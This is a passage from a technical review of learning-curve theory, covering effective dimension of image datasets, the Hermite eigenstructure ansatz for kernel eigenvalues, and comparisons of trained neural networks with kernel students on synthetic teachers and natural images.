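Spigler and colleagues resolve the paradox by replacing the pixel count with an effective dimension. In their theory, d matters because the distance between neighbouring inputs shrinks as n^(−1/d). Images occupy a small part of pixel space, so this distance can shrink much faster than the pixel count suggests. The team measured the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in random subsets of growing size. For MNIST it shrank as it does for random points on a 15-dimensional hypersphere, and for CIFAR-10 as on a 35-dimensional one. A tenfold increase in n shortens the distance by 14% in 15 dimensions, 6% in 35, and less than 0.1% in 3,072. The effective dimension for MNIST agrees with earlier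 estimates by other methods.

This makes the exponents plausible but does not test the theorem. The formula has two unknowns, the dimension and the smoothness, and the smoothness in the table was calculated from the measured β. The derivatives also cannot be literal, because labels that jump from −1 to +1 have no derivative at the class boundary. The model by Tomasini and colleagues in the previous section has such a jump, and with their MNIST values, d = 15 and χ = 6, it gives β = 7/21, or about 0.33. A moderately large exponent can therefore come from a scarcity of images near the boundary as well as from a smooth target.

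The effective dimension also implies a decay rate for the student's eigenvalues. For a Laplace kernel they should fall as i^(−b) with b = (d + 1)/d, which is 1.07 for MNIST and 1.03 for CIFAR-10. The kernel matrices of Spigler and colleagues were consistent with this. Simon and colleagues, using 10,000 images per task, found exponents of roughly 1 on CIFAR-10 and slightly more on MNIST. This is a weak check, because the pixel counts also give values of b very close to 1. But it suggests that the student is not the bottleneck, since with b near 1, leakage would limit the student only if β exceeded 2.

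### Whole curves from a finite pool of images

The exponent of a learning curve doesn't determine its height. Bordelon and colleagues predicted both for MNIST by treating 8,000 of its images as the entire input distribution, with equal probability for each. The modes are then exactly the eigenvectors of the 8,000-by-8,000 kernel matrix, and the eigenvalue formula gives the whole curve. The student used the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network. The prediction matched both kernel regression with this kernel and an actual network trained on the same images. Groups of modes with larger eigenvalues were learned faster, as spectral bias implies.

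The calculation uses the labels of all 8,000 images, including those the student has not seen. It predicts the average error over the whole pool, which includes the student's training images. A ridgeless student makes no error on those, so with 4,000 of them the average is half the error on unseen images. Simon and colleagues used the same method with pools of about 10,000 images and tested the students on about 1,000 separate ones. They warn that the predicted error is too low unless n is much smaller than the pool. The eigenvalue calculation also takes about as long as training one kernel student on the whole pool, so the method explains a learning curve without saving labels or computing time.

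### Different features for teacher and student

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, studied a more general model in which the teacher and the student use different features (lists of numbers computed from each image). The label depends on a weighted sum of the teacher's features, and the student fits a weighted sum of its own. All features are jointly Gaussian, with any covariance. For the squared error and many other losses, they proved a formula for the training and test errors in the limit where n and the numbers of features grow in proportion.

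If the label is a weighted sum of the teacher's features, it equals the best linear prediction from the student's features plus an independent remainder. This remainder acts as label noise because the student's features cannot express it.

Nobody knows the teacher's features for real images, but under the squared error they turn out not to matter. Loureiro and colleagues proved that all linear teachers that reproduce every label in the dataset lead to the same prediction. The formula needs only the mean squared label, the covariance of the student's features, and the average product of each student feature with the label. They estimated these from the full dataset and compared the predictions with ridge regression on random subsets:

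- On odd and even MNIST digits, the theory reproduced the curves of four students. One used raw pixels, another 1,953 random features, and a third 1,953 features from fixed wavelet filters. The fourth used the kernel that the random features approach as their number grows. The theory also located the error peak that appears when n is close to the number of features.
- On Fashion-MNIST, the task was to separate clothing worn above the waist from clothing worn below it. The student's features came from the hidden layers of a fully connected network at several points during its training. The theory matched the training and test errors at each point.

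The Fashion-MNIST student uses a kernel learned by a network, so the theory can describe learned features once they exist, but not how the network learns them. The network had also trained on the full dataset, including the images later used for testing, so the curves do not show how well a network would perform after training on only n examples.

Loureiro and colleagues report that the theory breaks down when n is no longer small compared with the size of the dataset used to estimate the covariances. For a neural tangent kernel separating eights from nines, with 7,000 images in total, the predicted error falls to zero as n approaches 7,000, but the real error levels off. A kernel student can fit all 7,000 labels exactly, leaving no remainder, so the theory treats the labels as a noiseless target that the student can recover completely.

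The other limitation concerns classification. When the student was trained on MNIST with the squared error as the loss, the theory predicted the squared test error correctly but not the share of misclassified digits. The previous section traced this kind of failure to non-Gaussian predictions. For logistic regression, the theory failed on greyscale CIFAR-10 images but succeeded on similar-looking images that a generative network had produced and another network had labelled. On the real images, the distribution of the student's outputs had different tails from the predicted one.

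### The Hermite ansatz

Every prediction so far relies on statistics of the student's features or kernel, measured on a large set of images. These numbers do not explain which functions of an image the student finds easy. Karkada and colleagues replace the measurement with their polynomial formula for the modes of rotation-invariant kernels, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution. The full recipe has three steps:

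1. Calculate the covariance of the images and find its principal directions, with variances γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ …. Let z_j be the coordinate along direction j, scaled to variance 1.
2. Restrict the kernel to a sphere whose radius r is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. There the kernel depends only on x·x' and equals a sum of terms (c_k/k!)(x·x')^k. For a Gaussian kernel of length scale w, c_k = e^(−r²/w²) w^(−2k).
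3. Choose a power k_j for each direction, with total degree k = k_1 + k_2 + …. The corresponding mode is the product of the Hermite polynomials of degree k_j in z_j, and its eigenvalue is

λ = c_k γ_1^(k_1) γ_2^(k_2) ….

Hermite polynomials are the polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a standard Gaussian distribution. The first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2.

The one-dimensional case shows where the Hermite polynomials come from. A Gaussian kernel that is wide compared with the data behaves like a list of features 1, x/w, x²/(√2 w²), …, each much smaller than the one before. The first mode is therefore almost constant, and the second is proportional to x. The third uses x², which is correlated with the constant, so its mean must be subtracted, giving z² − 1 up to scale. Its eigenvalue is about γ²/w⁴, which matches the formula. For inputs spread uniformly over an interval,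 the same steps would give the Legendre polynomials.

Suppose the three leading directions have variances 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 and the student is a Gaussian kernel with w = 2. The formula gives these eigenvalues, relative to that of the constant mode:

| Mode | Degree | Relative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| z_2 | 1 | 0.025 |
| (z_1² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.016 |
| z_3 | 1 | 0.005 |
| z_1 z_2 | 2 | 0.003 |
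| (z_1³ − 3z_1)/√6 | 3 | 0.002 |

The student learns a quadratic function of the first direction before a linear function of the third. If the inputs were spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, it would learn all the linear functions before any quadratic ones. Karkada and colleagues found that modelling the images as a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction predicted clearly wrong learning curves, so the unequal variances matter.

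### Where the ansatz holds

Karkada and colleagues compared the formula with the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of actual kernel matrices and found good agreement on several image datasets. They also looked for conditions under which the formula fails.

The kernel must be wide compared with the data, so that the eigenvalues of each degree are much smaller than those of the degree below. On synthetic Gaussian data with a largest variance of about 0.83, the agreement broke down once the length scale shrank to about 1.

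Kernels with a kink at zero distance, such as the Laplace kernel, also need inputs of nearly equal length, because the formula uses the kernel's values only on a sphere. Lengths are nearly equal when many directions share the variance. Karkada and colleagues measure this by (Σγ_j)²/Σγ_j², which they call the effective dimension, though it differs from the nearest-neighbour quantity of Spigler and colleagues. An effective dimension of about 20 was enough for the Laplace kernel, but it is only about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. For the Laplace and neural tangent kernels, they therefore partly evened out the variances and scaled every image to the same length. Even then, the Laplace kernel's predicted eigenvalues eventually grow with the degree, so they cut the series off at a degree between 5 and 10.

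Finally, the data must be close enough to Gaussian, though they do not define "close enough" precisely. The agreement was best on CIFAR-10 and got worse on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics, in that order. The ansatz therefore works better on the more complicated images than on MNIST, the usual test case for this theory. Turnbull and Simon found the same limit with inputs that are themselves small datasets. Their modes are Hermite polynomials if all the inputs follow one linear rule, but mixing several rules makes the inputs non-Gaussian and changes the modes. There is also no general proof that the ansatz gives the right learning curves. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) states a version of the ansatz as a conjecture, namely that a target's squared coefficients have asymptotically the same distribution in the Hermite polynomials as in the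 true modes.

### Learning curves without a kernel matrix

The ansatz gives the eigenvalues, but the eigenvalue formula also needs the target's coefficients. Karkada and colleagues estimated these from 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 Hermite polynomials. On real images the polynomials overlap slightly, so a simple projection counts some of the target's weight more than once. They removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees, and treated the part of the target that the polynomials could not fit as noise.

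With these inputs, the formula predicted the test error of kernel students on several kinds of target:

- For real labels, their tasks included vehicles against animals on CIFAR-5m and even against odd numbers on SVHN. The predictions followed the measured curves for both Gaussian and Laplace kernels.
- For targets made of a single polynomial of ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they predicted how many examples a Laplace student needs to bring the error down to 0.5. The prediction included the constant in front, not only the scaling.
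- For random targets drawn from a Gaussian process with power-law coefficients, the predictions matched a student with a neural tangent kernel.

These results depend on how the images are prepared. When the images were not scaled to equal length, the predictions for the Laplace kernel on real labels failed.

The method still uses far more labels than the student does at most points on the curve. Karkada and colleagues expect it to work only for students trained on no more examples than the labelled sample contains, so it cannot forecast the effect of ten times as much data. Unlike diagonalising a kernel matrix, it needs only one set of coefficients for all rotation-invariant kernels. It also avoids some of the errors caused by using a finite pool of images. When Karkada and colleagues instead diagonalised a kernel matrix of 25,000 images, the predictions got worse as n approached 25,000.

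### The same order in trained networks

These predictions all concern students with a fixed kernel. Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the ansatz is informative about networks whose features change during training. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, each on a single Hermite polynomial of Gaussian data or of CIFAR-5m images. Every training step used a fresh batch of 1,024 inputs. They measured training time as the number of steps until the error fell below 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate.

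They checked that the networks were in the feature regime by examining the first-layer weights in a smaller experiment. After training, these weights were concentrated on the input directions that the target depended on, whereas in the lazy regime they would hardly have changed.

The networks learned the polynomials in the order of their eigenvalues λ, as predicted with the neural tangent kernel. The training time was proportional to λ^(−1/2). Changing the depth, width, learning rate, batch size or variances of the data did not affect this exponent. Scaling the networks' output so that they trained in the lazy regime changed the relationship to λ^(−1), as kernel theory predicts. Scaling the output in the opposite direction, so that the features changed even more, gave about λ^(−0.4).

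When the eigenvalues of two polynomials differ by a factor of 25, like those of z_1 and z_3 in the example above, a lazy network needs 25 times as long to learn the harder one, while a network in the feature regime needs only 5 times as long. Feature learning therefore keeps the kernel's learning order but narrows the differences in learning time, so predictions from the kernel's eigenvalues would overestimate how hard the later polynomials are for such a network.

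The experiment measured training time with unlimited data, not test error after training on n examples, so it gives no value of β for trained networks. Its targets were also single polynomials. Image labels combine thousands of them, and a network that learns some first may change its features in ways that make the others easier to learn.

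## Neural networks trained on synthetic teachers

Several groups have trained networks on examples from a known teacher and compared the networks' learning curves with those of kernel students. Kernels do as well as networks or better when the target is a draw from an isotropic Gaussian process, but trained networks can need far fewer examples when the target depends on only a few inputs or comes from a small network.

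### Random functions on a sphere

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, drew targets from Gaussian processes on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The training inputs are uniformly random on the sphere and the labels have no noise. The smoothness ν_T again counts the derivatives of a typical draw. The student is a network with one hidden layer of H ReLU units,

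f(x) = (1/H) Σ a_h max(w_h·x, 0),

where w_h is the vector of input weights of unit h and a_h is its output weight. It has no bias terms, so the teacher leaves out the components of odd degree above 1, which this network cannot represent.

Petrini and colleagues let the number of hidden neurons, H, go to infinity in two ways. In the lazy regime, the network becomes kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. In the feature regime, the hidden neurons' weight vectors w_h move during training. They model the result as the network that fits the training data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute output weights |a_h|, where each w_h has length 1.

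That sum comes from weight decay, the usual penalty in network training, which adds up the squares of all parameters. For one unit the penalty is a_h² + |w_h|². Doubling w_h and halving a_h leaves the output unchanged, so training can lower the penalty by rescaling the two until |a_h| = |w_h|, where it reaches its minimum of 2|a_h||w_h|. After rescaling every w_h to length 1, this is a penalty on absolute values (L1). The kernel student instead minimises a sum of squares (L2).

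The two penalties lead to very different solutions. Suppose there is one training input with label 1, and two hidden units whose outputs at that input are 1 and 0.9. The L1 penalty puts all the weight on the first unit, because the second would need a weight of 1.11 to fit the label alone. The L2 penalty splits the weight almost evenly, 0.55 and 0.50. With n labels, the L1 problem has a solution with at most n non-zero weights, however wide the network is.

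An infinitely wide network in the feature regime behaves like a network with about n units. Its prediction is a sum of ReLU functions, each with a crease along the whole surface w_h·x = 0. The lazy prediction is a sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. Each kernel function averages over infinitely many ReLU units, which smooths out the creases and leaves a kink only at the training input and the point opposite it. The lazy prediction is therefore smoother whenever d is above 2.

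### The two exponents

For the tangent kernel and the feature regime, Petrini and colleagues derive

β_lazy = min(2ν_T, 2d)/(d − 1) and β_feature = min(2ν_T, d + 2)/(d − 1).

The lazy formula is the grid theorem applied to the sphere's surface, which has d − 1 dimensions. Both students recover the target's modes up to a degree k of about n^(1/(d−1)). The error beyond that degree comes partly from the target's own modes, which give the term 2ν_T in both formulas, and partly from spurious modes that the student adds through its kinks. For a smooth target, the spurious modes contribute an error of order k^(−2d) in the lazy regime and k^(−(d+2)) in the feature regime.

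| Input dimension d | β for very smooth targets, tangent kernel | β for very smooth targets, feature regime | Tie when ν_T is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | always |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 6 |

In ten dimensions, ten times as much data cuts the tangent kernel's error by a factor of about 170 and the feature regime's by about 22. For a rough target, such as one with ν_T = 1/2, both have β = 1/9.

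Part of this result follows from the optimality of the matched student, whose exponent is 2ν_T/(d − 1). The tangent kernel reaches this exponent as long as ν_T is at most d, so in ten dimensions no network can have a better exponent than the tangent kernel on targets with up to ten derivatives. A network could still match the tangent kernel, but the feature regime has a smaller exponent for ν_T between 6 and 10. Above 10, leakage limits the tangent kernel too, so some other learner could beat it, but the feature regime's exponent stays at 1.3.

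The derivation is a scaling argument, which Petrini and colleagues checked by simulation. With a constant target in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions, the measured exponents agreed with the predictions, except at large n in two dimensions, where gradient descent had not converged. The exponents also agreed for random targets of varying smoothness in five dimensions. Gradient descent with a small L1 penalty takes impractically long to reach the exact minimum, but the test error settles much earlier.

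Petrini and colleagues also trained networks with no penalty, starting from very small weights. Gradient descent did not find the solution with the smallest L1 norm, but it still found a sparse one, in which the number of distinct active units grew in proportion to n. The exponents were the same. The drop in performance therefore comes from sparsity and does not require weight decay, but it depends on the ReLU's kink. For smooth activation functions, they expect feature learning still to hurt performance on such targets, but by changing the constants rather than β.

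### Fully connected networks on images

Petrini and colleagues then asked whether the same mechanism harms networks on real images. They found that wide fully connected networks trained in the feature regime on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had higher test error than a support vector machine using the exact tangent kernel.

Their explanation concerns small deformations. Shifting each pixel by about one position, smoothly across the image, rarely changes what the image shows, so a good predictor's output should hardly change either. A fully connected network cannot represent this kind of smoothness with a few hidden units. They measured sensitivity to deformations by dividing the average squared change in the output under such a deformation by the change under random noise of the same size. The ratio was consistently smaller for the lazy predictor on all three datasets.

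Feature learning also had a benefit on Fashion-MNIST, where the feature-regime networks were less sensitive to noise in the border pixels, which carry little information about the clothing. This benefit was too small to reverse the ranking. The evidence for the deformation account is correlational, since no experiment made the feature-regime predictor smoother and then measured its error again.

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) reports that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions of the input, but can do worse than kernels when the task is unaffected by rotations or smooth deformations. Convolutional networks do learn to ignore deformations, and those that ignore them more tend to perform better.

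### A small network as the teacher

*Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (Winther, 2000) compares a Gaussian process student with a Bayesian neural network when the teacher is a two-layer network. The teacher has d inputs and H hidden units with random Gaussian input weights and an S-shaped activation function. The Gaussian process student uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network of the same type.

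Winther's theory predicts that this student's learning curve does not depend on H. The calculation uses a Gaussian approximation, and Winther was surprised that simulations agreed even for a teacher with a single hidden unit. The approximation is unnecessary if one averages over teachers. The student's prediction is linear in the labels, so its expected squared error depends on the teacher only through the covariance of the target's values, as in the error formula of the first section. A random network with H units has the same covariance as the Gaussian process it approaches as H goes to infinity, so a kernel student has the same expected squared error on both.

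The drawback is that learning happens in stages, as described earlier, and the components of order s take on the order of d^s examples. The teacher's function is odd, so the components of order 3 come after the linear ones.

The Bayesian network has the teacher's number of hidden units and the correct prior, which makes its posterior mean the best possible prediction for this teacher. Its learning curve has two phases:

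- With few examples, all its hidden units are alike and the network is effectively linear. In this phase its learning curve coincides with that of the Gaussian process.
- At a number of examples proportional to dH, the number of input weights, each hidden unit aligns with a different unit of the teacher. The network then learns the components of every order at once.

For d = 30, H = 5 and a noise variance of 0.01, the predicted jump comes at n = 2.51dH, or about 380 examples. The Gaussian process needs thousands of examples to learn even the third-order terms, because there are 4,060 products of three different inputs. In simulations, an approximate algorithm for the Bayesian network found the aligned solution, and its error dropped well below that of the Gaussian process. The algorithm needed a heuristic adjustment to find this solution, and it often stayed in the linear solution past the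 predicted jump.

An infinite network can also represent the teacher, since it contains every smaller network, but its prior gives a vanishing probability to functions that need only five units. Winther concluded that limiting the size of a network can help even a Bayesian, contrary to an earlier argument that Bayesians have no statistical reason to do so.

### Wide teachers

Several 2025 papers find similar phases for other network sizes and training methods. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies teachers whose width is proportional to d, with n proportional to d². When data are scarce, a Bayesian student recovers only the combinations Σ a_h w_h and Σ a_h w_h w_hᵀ of the teacher's weights, not the individual units. According to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*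 (2025), above a critical ratio of n to d², the student aligns a finite fraction of its units with the teacher's, which lowers the test error.

*Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) studies students that minimise a penalised training error instead of averaging over a posterior. The students can end in a memorisation phase or in a phase where they align with the teacher's units. The best penalty is near the boundary beyond which alignment is the only stable outcome.

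Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, followed the individual hidden units and obtained an exponent for the whole learning curve. Their teacher is

f(x) = Σ a_i g(w_i·x),

with Gaussian inputs, a known activation function g, and random input vectors w_i at right angles to each other. The number of units H is again proportional to d. The output weights are unequal and fall as i^(−ρ), so that a few units matter most. A Bayesian student knows everything except the vectors w_i.

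To see when the student learns unit i, subtract from each label what the student already predicts about the other units. What remains is a_i g(w_i·x) plus noise of variance σ_T² + E, the same sum as in Sollich's theory of kernel students. The signal-to-noise ratio of unit i is then

(n/d) a_i²/(σ_T² + E).

If this ratio is below a threshold that depends only on g, the student learns nothing about w_i. Above the threshold, its estimate suddenly has a positive overlap with the true vector. As n grows, the units cross the threshold one by one in order of their output weights, and the learning curve falls in small steps. In a kernel student, the learned fraction of each mode instead rises smoothly from the first example.

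A learned unit contributes an error of order d/n, because the student has to estimate its d input weights from n examples. An unlearned unit contributes an error of order a_i². If ρ is above 1/2, the number of learned units grows as

H_c ≈ (n/d)^(1/(2ρ)),

and the total error is of order H_c d/n. This gives two regimes:

- While some units remain unlearned, β = 1 − 1/(2ρ). For ρ = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learned units and halves the error.
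- After n reaches about H^(2ρ) d, the student has learned all the units and more data only refines them, so β = 1.

The error depends on the input dimension d only through the ratio n/d, and the exponent does not depend on d. A kernel student would do much worse. In one experiment, d = 200, H = 100 and g(u) = tanh(2u). That teacher has 20,000 input weights, while a kernel student would need on the order of d³/6, or 1.3 million, examples to learn the cubic part of the function.

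Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary networks on this teacher with Adam. With 40,000 examples and ρ = 1, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one of the same width, because the wider student fitted directions that the data could not determine. Students with about H_c units followed both predicted exponents until the end of the curve, where the weakest 5% or so of the units remained unlearned. The cause could be a limit on what efficient algorithms can find, or the training settings.

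The theory rests on a heuristic from statistical physics, not a proof. Monte Carlo simulations of the Bayesian student agreed with it, but Nguyen and Barbier started those simulations with the learnable units already equal to the teacher's. The simulations therefore confirm the predicted error and overlaps, but not the number of units a student would find without this initialisation. The sudden jumps also require an activation function with no quadratic component, such as any odd function. A single ReLU unit has no threshold.

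When the teacher has two hidden layers, the first of width H_1, the student learns nothing until n is of order H_1 d. The error then falls as H_1 d/n for any output weights.

### Staircases and hidden directions

A trained network can also have a large advantage when the teacher is not a network. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared trained networks with their own tangent kernels on two kinds of target that depend on only a small part of the input.

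The first is a staircase function. Its inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and a simple example is

f(z) = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3.

In the function z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3, each product contains one input that the earlier terms lack, and the lower terms help a learner find the higher ones. At first, z_1 is the only input that correlates with the label. After finding it, the learner can multiply the label by z_1, which gives 1 + z_2 + z_2z_3 because z_1² = 1, and z_2 correlates with this result. If the function were z_1z_2z_3 alone, no single input would correlate with the label, so the learner would have no first input to find.

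Göring and colleagues used d = 30 and a sum of eight products involving eight of the inputs. The products can be ordered so that each brings in exactly one new input, and the longest contains seven. (Their appendix defines a staircase by at least one new input per product. The condition should be at most one, since otherwise a single long product would qualify.)

The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network stays fixed during training, and it cannot learn the whole staircase function from 20,000 examples. It treats all 30 inputs alike, so it gives the same eigenvalue to all 2,035,800 products of seven inputs. By the conservation law of Simon and colleagues, the fractions of all modes that a kernel student recovers add up to at most the number of training examples. The student therefore recovers on average less than 1% of each seven-input product, including the one in the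 target. That product accounts for 1 of the 8 units of variance in the target, so the student's error is at least 0.98. Göring and colleagues report an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a network with four hidden layers trained on the same number of examples.

The second target is a multi-index function, which depends on the input only through its components along a few hidden directions. In the experiment, it is a random polynomial of degree 5 in 3 directions of a 20-dimensional Gaussian input. A learner that knows the directions has to fit 56 coefficients, while a kernel that treats all directions alike has to fit 42,504 for the degree-5 terms alone.

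On both targets, the networks and their kernels had similar errors for small training sets. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors became orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'. This critical training set size did not depend on the width of the network, as long as the network was wide enough and the learning rates were scaled correctly with width.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the learning curve of a wide convolutional network stayed close to that of its tangent kernel up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which, unlike the staircase, have most of their weight on modes with large kernel eigenvalues.

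### Changed representations do not guarantee generalisation

Feature learning seems to explain the networks' advantage, and researchers commonly measure it by how far a network's representation moves during training. Göring and colleagues tested whether such measures predict generalisation by training networks on true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, so a measure of useful features should differ between the two cases.

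One measure compares the tangent kernel after training with the kernel at the start. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it did not distinguish true from shuffled labels, but on the staircase it did, from about 3,000 examples onwards. Multiplying the network's output by 100, which reduces how much the kernel changes, removed this difference but hardly changed the test error on the true labels.

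Another measure counts how many modes of the last hidden layer account for 95% of the trained function. It also failed to separate true from shuffled labels, on both the images and the staircase. The count did track the test error when computed for the target function instead of the trained one, but this requires knowing the target.

These tests show that a network can change its representation a great deal without learning anything general. They are less informative about networks trained on the same true labels, where larger changes could still accompany lower error. Petrini and colleagues covered that case in their sphere experiments, where networks whose features changed did worse.

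Which weights change seems to matter more than how much they change in total. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained networks with 512 hidden units on a sparse parity, the product of 4 out of 35 inputs. They used gradient descent with added noise, which samples from a Bayesian posterior. The network's output abruptly began to correlate with the target between 100 and 1,000 examples. Only 9 of the 512 units aligned strongly with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. The corresponding fixed-kernel student improved smoothly and slowly, as expected with 52,360 possible products of four inputs.

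Göring, Nam and colleagues explain the gain by a feedback loop. Units that happen to align slightly better receive larger updates, and as they improve the fit, the signal reaching the other units weakens. To test this explanation, the group first built a theory in which every unit follows the same distribution and all inputs have the same prior variance. It predicted roughly when learning starts but greatly underestimated how fast the error then falls. When they gave each input its own variance, determined by the data, the theory closely matched the trained networks across training set sizes and noise levels. The targets in these tests depend on few inputs, which favours this mechanism. They leave open how it extends to deeper networks or to smooth targets such as those on the sphere.

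### What the choice of teacher decides

The choice of teacher determines much of the outcome of these comparisons. When the teacher is a Gaussian process, a neural network can at best equal the matched kernel student. When the teacher is a neural network, a Bayesian neural network predicts best, and a kernel can at best equal it.

A kernel student has the same average error on data from either teacher, because that error depends only on the covariance the teachers share. A network can do better only by learning regularities that the covariance does not capture, and a Gaussian process teacher has none.

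With Winther's teacher, the Bayesian network's advantage over the kernel shrinks as the number of hidden units, H, grows. For d = 30, the network's jump comes at about 75 examples per hidden unit, while the kernel needs about 4,000 examples to learn the cubic components. With five hidden units, the network therefore needs about a tenth as many examples as the kernel, and with around 50 units the two need roughly the same number. As H grows further, the teacher approaches a Gaussian process and the best student approaches a kernel.

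A teacher built from a Gaussian process draw can favour networks. Suppose the target is f(x) = g(u·x), where g is a one-dimensional Gaussian process draw and u is a direction. If u is the same for every draw, f is a Gaussian process and the matched student uses a kernel that varies only along u. If the teacher also draws u at random, f is no longer a Gaussian process, although its covariance is isotropic. A student with a kernel chosen in advance must then use its examples to learn about all directions, while a network can learn u from the labels. Results for isotropic Gaussian process teachers therefore do not cover the kind of target on which feature learning helps most.

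Knowing the teacher is not enough to establish how large the gap is, or whether a practical algorithm reaches the best possible error. The optimality theorem does not rule out feature learning doing equally well on the sphere, and a calculation was needed to show that the network's sparse solution gives it a lower exponent. A small network that fits a staircase or a parity always exists, but only training can show how many examples gradient descent needs to find it.

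## Neural networks and their own kernels on natural data

Natural data has no known teacher, so researchers cannot compare a network's error with the best possible error. They can still compare the network with its own tangent kernel by training both on the same images. If their learning curves had the same exponent β, kernel theory would predict how fast the network improves with data. The exponents differed in the most direct test, from 2022, and several groups have developed theories in which the kernel adapts to the data.

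### The 2022 comparison

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared three students:

- a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer
- the network's kernel at initialisation, computed from the gradients of its output before training
- the infinite-width kernel, which the kernel at initialisation approaches as the network gets wider

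Vyas and colleagues scaled the network's weights so that all three students would make the same predictions at infinite width. They trained all three with the same optimiser to minimise squared error on labels of +1 and −1, so any gap between the students comes from the network's finite width. They stopped training where the test error was lowest and counted misclassified test images, so their exponents describe classification error rather than squared error.

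One task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and the other, which used a slightly different network, was to tell even from odd digits in SVHN.

| Student | β, dogs and horses | Data needed to halve the error | β, house numbers | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times as much | 0.28 | 12 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much | 0.22 | 23 times as much |
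| Kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much | 0.19 | 38 times as much |

The exponents depend partly on the formula that Vyas and colleagues fitted, A(1/n + c)^β, where the constant c lets the error level off at large n. On dogs and horses, the network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average log-log slope of only 0.27. The data requirements in the table do not include the effect of this levelling off.

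The network's exponent stayed above those of the kernels under most changes to the training. On dogs and horses it was about 0.28 with both 16 and 1,024 channels, and between 0.26 and 0.33 with a learning rate ten times lower or three times higher. It also stayed well above the kernels' exponents with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, or when training continued to convergence.

However, a learning rate 1,000 times smaller reduced the network's exponent to 0.204, between those of the two kernels. Much of the advantage on images therefore seems to depend on a large learning rate. On a synthetic task, where the label was the product of two of 30 noisy signs, the network still beat both kernels at learning rates so small that lowering them further did not change the result.

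With 4,000 training images, widening the network steadily improved its initial kernel, while the network itself improved and then got worse. Both errors approached that of the infinite-width kernel, the initial kernel's from above and the network's from below. The network's decline in performance was clearer on SVHN, where training on only 1,000 images made it feasible to try 4,096 channels.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

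If the initial kernel is a poor substitute for the network, one can compute the tangent kernel after training. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on n images, extracted its kernel and fitted that kernel to the same images. The kernel's learning curve was very close to the network's. One can therefore describe the network's learning as two steps, finding a kernel and then fitting the labels with it.

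But the kernel found in this way depends on n. A single kernel extracted from a network trained on 16,000 images and used at every n had an exponent of 0.103, and one from 64,000 images had an exponent of 0.097. (A figure caption gives the larger training set as 32,000 images.) These exponents are lower than the initial kernel's 0.185, but the pre-trained kernels are not worse students. The kernel from 64,000 images had a lower error than the one from 16,000. A kernel that already contains information from many labels starts with a low error, so it has less to gain from additional examples.

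The kernel also kept improving as the training set grew. They trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, extracted each network's kernel and fitted it to 500 images. The error fell over the whole range, so even the largest training set did not produce a final kernel that could be treated as fixed.

Earlier researchers had concluded that the kernel changes rapidly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stabilises. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel at many points in training and fitted each version to all 64,000 images. The kernel's error hardly changed for about 140 batches, roughly half an epoch. The error then fell as a power of training time until the measurements ended at 32 epochs, when the network misclassified fewer than 5% of its training images. The earlier observations are compatible with this, because a power law plotted on linear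 axes looks like a rapid change followed by a slow one.

A trained network's kernel is still useful for describing that network. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error by a quantity calculated from the gradients at the trained parameters. For a model that is linear in its parameters, this quantity equals Σ [μ_i/(μ_i + ε)]², where μ_i are the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix and ε is the strength of weight decay. This has the same form as the sum Σ L_i² in the eigenvalue formula. The bound applies to new noisy labels at the training inputs, not to new inputs. It can be calculated only after training, so it cannot forecast a learning curve from the initial kernel.

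### Later measurements

More recent work confirms that the kernel keeps changing, but suggests that wide networks with little data come close to a fixed kernel. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked the trace of the tangent kernel. The trace is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues and measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. It grew throughout training, and grew faster relative to the fall in training loss when the dataset was larger.

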